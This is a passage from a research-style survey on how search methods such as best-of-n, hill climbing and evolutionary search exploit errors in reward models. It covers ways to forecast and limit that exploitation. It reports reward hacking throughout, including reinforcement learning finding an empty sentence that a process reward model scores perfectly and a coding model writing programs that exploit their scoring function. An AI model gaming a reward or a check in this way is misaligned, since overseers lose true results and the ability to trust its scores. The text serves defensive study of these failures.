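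Best-of-n is a useful control because its results don't depend on moves. Statistics about moves should therefore not improve the forecast once it includes the joint distribution of reward and quality. If they appear to improve it anyway, they are probably a proxy for some general difference between good and bad reward models.

A smaller experiment could test ruggedness by adding two kinds of artificial error to one reward model. The smooth error gives each word a random weight and adds up the weights, so changing one word barely changes the error. The rugged error assigns every text its own fixed random number, so neighbouring texts have unrelated errors. If both errors have the same distribution and are independent of quality, preference accuracy and the best-of-n curve will be the same for both. Under hill climbing, the toy calculation in the section on ruggedness predicts that early steps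 should gain less quality per point of reward with the rugged error, and that the smooth error should build up for longer. If neither happened, the theory would have failed its simplest test on text.

Tests should vary the search settings as well as the budget, because a study that used only one temperature and one set of moves could mistake an effect of candidate diversity for an effect of the reward landscape. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, tested best-of-n and tree search on mathematics problems. As the number of samples grew, the reward models more often replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. Raising the sampling temperature steadily lowered best-of-n's accuracy, although majority voting stayed accurate until the temperature passed 0.9. Tree search did best with about five branches at each step and worse with many more.

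### What the simpler predictors measure

Preference accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as true quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts best-of-n performance, but high accuracy is not enough for good results in reinforcement learning. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), one reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm. Versions of accuracy that weight errors by their harm usually predicted reinforcement learning results better, but the correlation could still be weak. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that accuracy need not reflect reliability, and builds its own measure of reliability from the best-of-n curve.

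Accuracy also depends on which pairs of responses are compared. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may be misleading if the benchmark's responses differ from those the language model actually writes. For a local search, the relevant pairs are neighbours, meaning responses one move apart. In the toy landscapes from the section on ruggedness, accuracy on unrelated pairs is 85% whether the error is rugged or smooth, but accuracy on neighbouring pairs is 73% with rugged error and 93% with smooth error. Accuracy on neighbouring pairs may therefore be the simplest landscape statistic to test first.

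Ensemble disagreement is the spread in scores that separately trained reward models give the same response. Measuring it requires no ratings, so a researcher can track it throughout a search. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* cites several methods that penalize uncertain responses during reinforcement learning. Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share.

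The third predictor, the covariance of reward with true quality, comes from the Price equation, which George Price published in evolutionary biology in 1970. For one generation of a search, the change in average quality is

Cov(w, u)/w̄ + E[w·Δu]/w̄,

where w is the number of offspring a response leaves, w̄ is the average of w, u is the response's quality, and Δu is the average change in quality from the response to its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of the moves.

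Suppose a search starts with the four responses in the egg example and chooses parents in proportion to their reward. Selection raises average quality from 3 to 3.15. If each parent then undergoes one random move, average quality falls back to 3. The covariance captures only the effect of selection. Landscape statistics can improve on it by forecasting the effect of the moves, or how both effects will change as the search proceeds.

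A weak covariance can signal a problem, but it may not show how bad the outcome will be. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with reinforcement learning and tracked the correlation between the reward being optimized and the true reward. The correlation stayed near zero and often dipped below it while the optimized reward climbed. A correlation of exactly zero would predict no change in accuracy, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points.

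### Forecasts fixed before training

The most rigorous test of the covariance so far comes from reinforcement learning. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model to change how much it rewarded four features: headers and bold type, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of resources. They made eight edited versions and a placebo, which went through the same retraining but with no intended change to what it rewarded. They then trained each of six starting language models separately against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs.

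Before the runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored them with every reward model. They forecast that each feature would change in proportion to

Cov(f, Δr),

where f is the amount of the feature in a response and Δr is the change in the response's reward caused by the edit. They computed the covariance within each prompt and averaged it over prompts. This is the selection term of the Price equation, with the feature in place of quality.

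After 200 steps, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which it agreed across the six starting models. It explained 82% of the variation in formatting and length. Wang and colleagues excluded two edits from these results under a rule they had set in advance, because the edits made responses run to the length limit.

The covariance forecast was compared with one based on deletions, which measures how far the reward drops when a feature is removed and the rest of the response stays the same. A deletion is a move, so this measurement is close to a landscape statistic. The deletion forecast explained only 50% of the variation. It did well on formatting but explained 7% of the changes in length, while the covariance explained 84%. Reinforcement learning makes whole responses more or less likely instead of editing them, which may be why measuring edits was less useful.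 The result could differ for a search that edits its candidates.

The deletions also provide a rare measurement of epistasis in a preference reward model. Across 18,537 responses, deleting headers and bold type lowered the reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, which is 0.283 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the pairwise epistasis is −0.283. The held-out score, an average of two stronger reward models, had an epistasis of +0.142. The reward error therefore had an epistasis of −0.424, larger in magnitude than that of either score. This is only one pair of features, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the interaction predicts anything.

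The same covariance method can forecast the gap between the reward and the held-out score. This gap is the reward error e when the held-out score stands in for u. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six remaining edits by their effect on the gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking at step 25 also had a correlation of −0.77 with the one at step 200. The reversal recurred in a replication that equalized the spread of the rewards, and with a different training algorithm.

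Wang and colleagues also replaced the original reward model with three better-trained ones. The forecast ranked the three correctly both early and late. This is encouraging, but a random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six.

The cause of the reversal is uncertain. The late rise in error tended to be larger when the language model had moved further from its starting point. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance after 400 training steps and found that the incentive to remove formatting had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another. But they had also predicted that quality would fall as the model moved further, and it did not do so consistently. All the experiments used one small language model and closely related reward models.

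Search experiments should record outcomes at several budgets and repeat the measurements partway through. If an experiment stopped after a few generations, a statistic could appear valid but rank reward models in the wrong order at deployment budgets.

### One reward model, two kinds of search

A forecast also has to be specific to a type of search. Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models in three ways: with small edits to solutions, a gradient search for high-scoring text, and reinforcement learning. The results of one test poorly predicted the results of the next.

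Edits that preserved a solution's meaning changed its average score by 0.04 or less. Edits that damaged its logic had very uneven effects. Adding a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 on Qwen-7B but only 0.15 on Skywork-7B. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered it by only 0.32 on Qwen and 0.20 on Skywork. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork penalizes this mismatch reliably and Qwen largely misses it, but Qwen's average score fell more.

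The gradient search added optimized text to eight flawed solutions, and the team then tested the same text on eight more from a different competition. The peak volumes measure the size of the high-scoring region around the added text.

| Reward model | Average score of the flawed solutions, before and after | Same text on the other solutions | Peak volume around optimized and random text | After reinforcement learning |
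|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 | 1.50 and 0.69 | Reward above 0.8, accuracy 4% or less |
| Skywork-7B | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 1.03 and 0.72 | Not tested |
| Qwen-7B | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 | 1.57 and 0.42 | Reward 1.0, accuracy 0% |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen-7B's resistance to its scoring rule, which gives a solution the score of its worst step. Text that improves one step doesn't raise the solution's score if another step still scores badly. Reinforcement learning could replace the whole solution, and it found the empty sentence about solving the problem step by step, which contains no bad step. An evolutionary search that rewrites entire responses could presumably do the same, so the gradient search's failure would have wrongly suggested that evolutionary search would fail too.

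Skywork-1.5B failed both tests. During reinforcement learning, the language model's average reward on new problems rose from 0.25 to 0.64, and rephrasing its solutions removed 43% of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to the solutions' content. But accuracy on the training problems was 4% or less, so most of the remaining gain was probably reward error too.

The peak around optimized text was 2.2 times as large as the one around random text for Skywork-1.5B, and 3.7 times as large for Qwen-7B, which resisted the attack. Three reward models are too few to rule out a relationship between peak volume and risk. The team also measured each peak after the search had found it, so they could not have used even a strong relationship to predict the risk beforehand.

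### Wide peaks and sharp slopes

Tiwari and colleagues associate exploitation with wide peaks, while Kim and Sim associate it with sharp ones, where the score drops steeply under the worst small change to an image. Kim and Sim estimate that change from a single gradient step, partly because the resulting sharpness measure correlated best with the preference models they used as held-out scores. The correlations they report are therefore probably somewhat inflated.

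Kim and Sim also fine-tuned image generators on the lowest reward near each image instead of the image's own reward. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the optimized score from 23.57 to 24.93 and lowered a held-out score from 20.55 to 20.21. With the flattened reward, the scores reached 32.02 and 21.53. This is better evidence that sharpness matters than the correlations are. But the optimized score also rose much further, so flattening may have made fine-tuning more effective in general as well as reducing exploitation. Kim and Sim also asked people to compare the images, but they treat the result only as supporting evidence because there were 17 raters.

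The two findings are compatible because a peak can be both wide and steep. For example, suppose two triangular peaks each extend 4 units on either side of the top. One is 4 points high, with a slope of 1 and an area of 16. The other is 8 points high, with a slope of 2 and an area of 32. The taller peak is sharper and has the larger volume.

Sharpness and volume can also give different results because sharpness depends on the worst direction, while volume describes the reward over a whole region. If a reward slopes steeply in one of 10,000 directions and is flat in the rest, a small random step typically changes the reward by about 1% as much as a step of the same length in the steep direction. The same point could therefore look flat in a test with random changes and sharp in a test of the worst change.

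For text, the closest equivalent to sharpness is the largest drop in reward score among several rewrites of a response. This drop tends to grow with the number of rewrites. If the score changes are normally distributed around zero, it averages 1.5 standard deviations among 10 rewrites and 2.5 among 100. The validation test should therefore use the same number of rewrites for every reward model. It should also measure sharpness around ordinary responses, because an auditor who has already found the exploit doesn't need to forecast it.

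### Why no measure can work for everything

Even a successful validation would not give us a measure that works for every reward model and search. In Altenberg's counterexample to fitness-distance correlation, a genetic algorithm using only crossover often found the best string. With only mutation, it reliably reached strings that were nearly as good but never found the best one, because a valley surrounds that string. No single difficulty score for that landscape could therefore be accurate for both searches.

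The share of offspring that score higher than their parents was a better predictor in Altenberg's experiment, but it has counterexamples too. On "long path" problems, the search can usually find an improvement, but the uphill path is so long that reaching the top takes a very long time. Measuring that share for high-scoring parents also required running the genetic algorithm to find them, so it saved no computation.

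Altenberg's example concerns only correlations near zero. He left open whether a strongly negative correlation can occur on a hard problem or a strongly positive one on an easy problem.

*A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (2007) proves that, if certain widely held assumptions in complexity theory are true, no measure computable in polynomial time can predict the difficulty of every problem, even approximately. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

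A simple case shows why such a measure would be surprising. Suppose each assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. A measure that always correctly predicted whether an exhaustive search would find a score of 1 would also show whether the formula has a solution, and no known method does that efficiently for all formulas.

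### A measure for one family

The theorem concerns all problems at once, so a measure could still work on a narrow family of reward models. Evidence from genetic programming, in which an evolutionary search writes programs, suggests that such a narrow measure is the better goal. *A comparison of predictive measures of problem difficulty for classification* tested a general landscape indicator on searches for programs that sort data into classes. The indicator did not appear to correlate with the searches' performance. Models fitted to descriptive features of classification problems predicted performance well, although they treated the search as a black box.

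A company that regularly retrains its reward model might be able to build a forecast from its own results if it kept the same base model, type of prompts and search. It could measure each new version, run the full search against it, and fit the forecast to the accumulated results. It could then use the forecast to rank candidate versions and choose those that most need a full trial. The company would have to validate the forecast again after any change to the language model that rewrites responses.

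Such a forecast could not certify that a new version is safe. If none of the earlier versions had a particular kind of exploit, the fitted model would have no data for recognizing it. The forecast would also have a short track record. Even if it had correctly classified 30 out of 30 new versions as safe or unsafe, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

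## Choosing the search strength and the score to search against

A developer whose audit finds reachable exploits can shorten the search, change the score, or change how the search moves and picks parents. No published study appears to have compared these options for evolutionary search or annealing against a preference reward model. Most of the evidence comes from best-of-n, and the entries in the table are inferences from how each option works.

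| Measure | Effect on the landscape or the search | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | Shortens the search and leaves the landscape as it is | Improvements that need a longer search |
| Averaging several reward models | Lowers peaks that only some of the models have | One reward call per model for every candidate |
| Taking the lowest of several scores | Cuts each peak down to the lowest model's score | The same calls, and good responses that one model underrates |
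| Penalty for unfamiliar responses | Lowers the score far from typical responses | About one more reward call per candidate, and some unusual good responses |
| Safety filter | Removes regions and leaves the rest at the same height | One filter call per candidate, and safe responses rejected by mistake |
| Likelihood term in the score | Lowers the score of improbable text | A language-model call per candidate, and a bias towards short or bland text |
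| Fluent moves | Changes which responses are neighbours | A language-model call per move |
| Removing flagged parents | Changes where the next moves start | A review of every candidate |

### Tuning best-of-n with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues developed for choosing n, has four steps.

1. Sample responses from the base model and record the reward and true quality of each. A stronger model can supply the quality ratings, and the developer needs to collect them only once.
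2. Replace each reward with its rank q among the samples, from 0 to 1.
3. Use the ratings to estimate Q(q), the average true quality at each rank.
4. Find the n that solves ∫ Q(q)(1 + n ln q) q^(n−1) dq = 0, and round it to a whole number.

The integral is the slope of expected quality with respect to n. The factor 1 + n ln q is positive above rank e^(−1/n), which is 0.92 at n = 12, and negative below it. Increasing n therefore raises expected quality as long as the responses above that rank are better, on a weighted average, than those below it.

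One of Khalaf and colleagues' examples can be solved by hand. True quality at rank q is proportional to q^12(1 − q), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It rises until rank 0.92 and then falls to zero at rank 1. Expected quality with n draws is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. It is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws, and 0.27 for 100. Any n from 8 to 19 gives at least 95% of the maximum, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies can choose an n somewhat below the estimate and lose little quality.

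The method also tunes soft best-of-n, which picks each of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the response's reward, instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, using an artificial reward that reversed the ranking of the best summaries. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit for robot-control models choosing among 75 candidates. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error.

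Gui and colleagues calculate the whole best-of-n curve up to K from K rated responses to a prompt, without solving an equation. For each n, they average the quality of the top-ranked response over all subsets of size n. They then cap n where the top of the ranking looks bad. Compared with always using 32 draws, this raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points across 65 combinations of task and reward model, and by 9.2 points on the six combinations with bad top ranks. Soft best-of-n did about as well, so the cap is mainly useful for showing which combinations need attention.

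### Why other searches need a pilot run

The guarantee that best-of-n has at most one turning point requires a fixed Q that also has at most one. Running an evolutionary or annealing search for longer changes which responses it produces, so it has no fixed Q. For example, a hill climber might pass through responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and true qualities of 3, 6, 4, 7 and 2. Quality peaks twice, at 6 and 7, so a rule that stopped at the first fall would miss the better response. Khalaf and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover even soft best-of-n, which changes only how the method chooses from the pool.

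HedgeTune's calibration data also has no ratings for estimating the quality of an edited response that outscores every sampled response, because that response is beyond the top rank.

The developer therefore has to run the actual search on fresh prompts, save the best response at several budgets, and rate those responses with a held-out score. This pilot must include the largest budget the developer is considering. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising best-of-n curve beyond the size of the pool, and there is even less reason to expect the trend to continue with local search.

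The choice of held-out score can change which search budget looks best. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two held-out evaluators from different model families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two such evaluators could easily rank budgets differently for open-ended text, so people should rate at least a sample of the pilot's results.

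### Combining reward models

Suppose one of five reward models overrates a response by 10 points and the other four score it correctly. Averaging the five reduces the error to 2 points, and taking the lowest score removes it. If all five overrate the response by 10 points, neither rule reduces the error.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a larger model as the gold score. In one version, they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws showed no overoptimization when they used the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. The plain average did overoptimize with the noisy labels. Reinforcement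 learning with either of the first two methods still needed a penalty on KL divergence, but only a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model.

Later results are less encouraging. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of σ², and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four evaluators reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have.

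Afrin and Shihab also drew 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems from a weak language model. Best-of-n chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time when it used the average score of five evaluators, 2.8 percentage points more than when it used the five separately. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement or weighting the evaluators by their error correlations did not clearly improve on the plain average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 result, since a pool of 32 answers seldom contains the extreme errors that appear among 12,500.

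For searches that react to earlier scores, their theory guarantees that the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here K is the number of candidates and v limits the spread of the averaged error. The guarantee holds only if each new candidate's error averages zero given everything the search has already seen. Local search breaks this condition when error is smooth, because candidates inherit most of their parents' error.

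In Jon and Bojar's translation search, a sum of three metrics raised the held-out score, while one metric alone lowered it, so combining scores can also help an evolutionary search. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble offers no protection when none of the models gives an exploit a low score. The worst-step rule has a similar weakness, since it protected Qwen-7B from a gradient search but not from an empty sentence. Each reward model added to the ensemble can also no longer provide a held-out score.

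### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of responses unlike those the base model normally writes. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's predictions are worse on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract its squared prediction error, times a weight, from the reward. The table gives best-of-n accuracy at its peak and at n = 512.

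| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the fall in accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy still fell somewhat, although Yu and colleagues state that it kept improving with n. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward worked best, so a developer who tests a penalty should also test it without the reward model.

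Some of the gain may come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format, which probably made it look unfamiliar. A penalty would do less against a wrong answer in the correct format.

The penalty weight matters but does not need fine tuning. On a scale where 0 is the reward alone and 1 is the penalty alone, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave final accuracies of 80.2% and 81.0%, while 0.2 gave 72.5%. Predictors that matched the reward model's features more closely worked slightly worse, probably because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well.

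All these results are for best-of-n. Nobody appears to have tested the penalty against an evolutionary search, which could select for responses that are both familiar and overrated, such as a correctly formatted answer with an invented fact.

### Searching behind a safety filter

When best-of-n runs behind a safety filter, the filter's errors and the reward model's errors interact. Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 adversarial prompts with 256 responses each, using a separate classifier to judge which responses were unsafe. They compared two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, on the same responses with the same filter. As n increased from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with Beaver but fell to 6.8% with Skywork.

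The difference came from how the reward models ranked the responses. In 1.6% of cases with either model, every response that passed the filter was unsafe. In a further 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, an unsafe response outscored a safe one that had also passed. A developer therefore has to test the filter and the reward model together, because the filter's accuracy alone would not have predicted which pairing was safer.

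Wachi and colleagues also tried a cautious rule that keeps the choice close to the distribution of responses that pass the filter. They prove that this rule limits how much the search can increase the share of unsafe responses, but it cannot remove those the filter lets through. With Skywork, the rule did worse than best-of-n, returning unsafe responses 8.7% of the time. They suggest, but do not show, that adaptive search may amplify the filter's mistakes more.

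### Changing the moves and the parents

Like choosing fluent neighbours, adding a likelihood term to the score discourages gibberish. The term is a small multiple of the response's log probability under the base model. At a weight of 0.01, the sequence from Kwa and colleagues' gradient search, at about −1,340 nats, would lose 13.4 points, far more than the 1.9 points of reward it gained over an average response. A fluent exploit only 10 nats less likely than a good response would lose 0.1 points relative to it. Longer responses also lose more because each token lowers the total, and dividing by length weakens the penalty. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends HedgeTune to this problem, using a small calibration set to choose how much weight to give the base model and the reward.

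Another option is to stop the search from building on exploits. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary search over programs. After each program is scored, a second AI agent reads the code and decides whether it exploits the scoring function. Vesper excludes flagged programs from the parent pool.

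The test task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The second agent flagged 8% to 17% of the programs that a stronger model wrote and none of those from a weaker one. Without this check, the stronger model's best recorded score exceeded 10 billion, although the best genuine solutions score about 2.636.

The results table in Ishibashi and colleagues' paper does not support their claim that the check improved the stronger model's search. The best valid score was 2.63599 without the check and the same or slightly lower with it. The check also used part of the token budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. Each setting had only two runs. The check clearly kept false results out of the rankings, but we still don't know whether it helped the search find better programs.

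With a reward model, the reviewer would be another learned model that also makes errors. Suppose 1% of candidates are exploits and the reviewer misses each one with an independent probability of 10%. In a search over 1,168 candidates, the size of MEMETRON's, at least one exploit would pass the reviewer 69% of the time, and selection would then favour it. If the developer used the held-out score as the reviewer, it would no longer be held out, because the search would be selecting for responses that pass it.

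### A worked decision

Suppose a company answers questions about repairing household appliances. It wants to run an evolutionary search that starts with 16 responses and scores up to 1,024 candidates per question. It will accept exploits in at most 1% of answers. The numbers here are invented. Reward and quality are on the same scale, and the base model averages zero on both.

On 100 questions, quality rises by 0.6 points per point of reward for moves from the starting responses, but by only 0.1 for moves from the ends of hill climbs. Of 3,000 climbs, 120 end at exploits, mostly answers with invented part numbers, on nine of the questions. Best-of-1,000 returns an exploit on only one question, so a test with independent samples would have understated the risk.

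**Pilot.** The company runs the full search on 200 new questions and has people rate the best response at four budgets.

| Candidates scored | Average reward | Average quality | Exploits returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 256 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 19 |

Best-of-n reaches a quality of 1.3 when it uses as many tokens as the 64-candidate search, so the evolutionary search is worth considering. The company also tries averaging three reward models at 256 candidates. The search still returns four exploits, all on questions where the single model had failed, which suggests that the three models share the error.

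Raising the search budget from 64 to 256 candidates adds 0.1 to average quality, with a standard error of 0.1, and returns five exploits instead of one, so the company chooses 64. Because one exploit in 200 answers is compatible with a true rate of 2.4%, the company rates another 800 answers at that budget and finds three exploits. This puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the exploit rate just below 1%. The company excludes the pilot answers from this calculation because it used them to choose the budget. It keeps a single reward model for the search and uses one of the others as a monitor.

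**Signs that should stop the search.** Two apply to individual questions, and in both cases the company returns the best of the 16 starting responses:

- The reward exceeds 4.0, which is higher than 99% of the rewards in the 64-candidate pilot.
- The reward rises while the monitor's score falls by more than 0.5 from its value for the best starting response.

Three apply to the whole system, and the company then switches to the starting responses for every question until it has investigated:

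- People find six or more exploits in a monthly sample of 500 answers. At the measured rate this would happen in about 1% of months, but if the rate rose to 2% it would happen in 93% of them.
- The same unusual phrase or part number begins to appear in answers to unrelated questions.
- Someone changes the reward model, the language model that rewrites responses, or its prompt. The company then repeats the pilot before turning the search back on.
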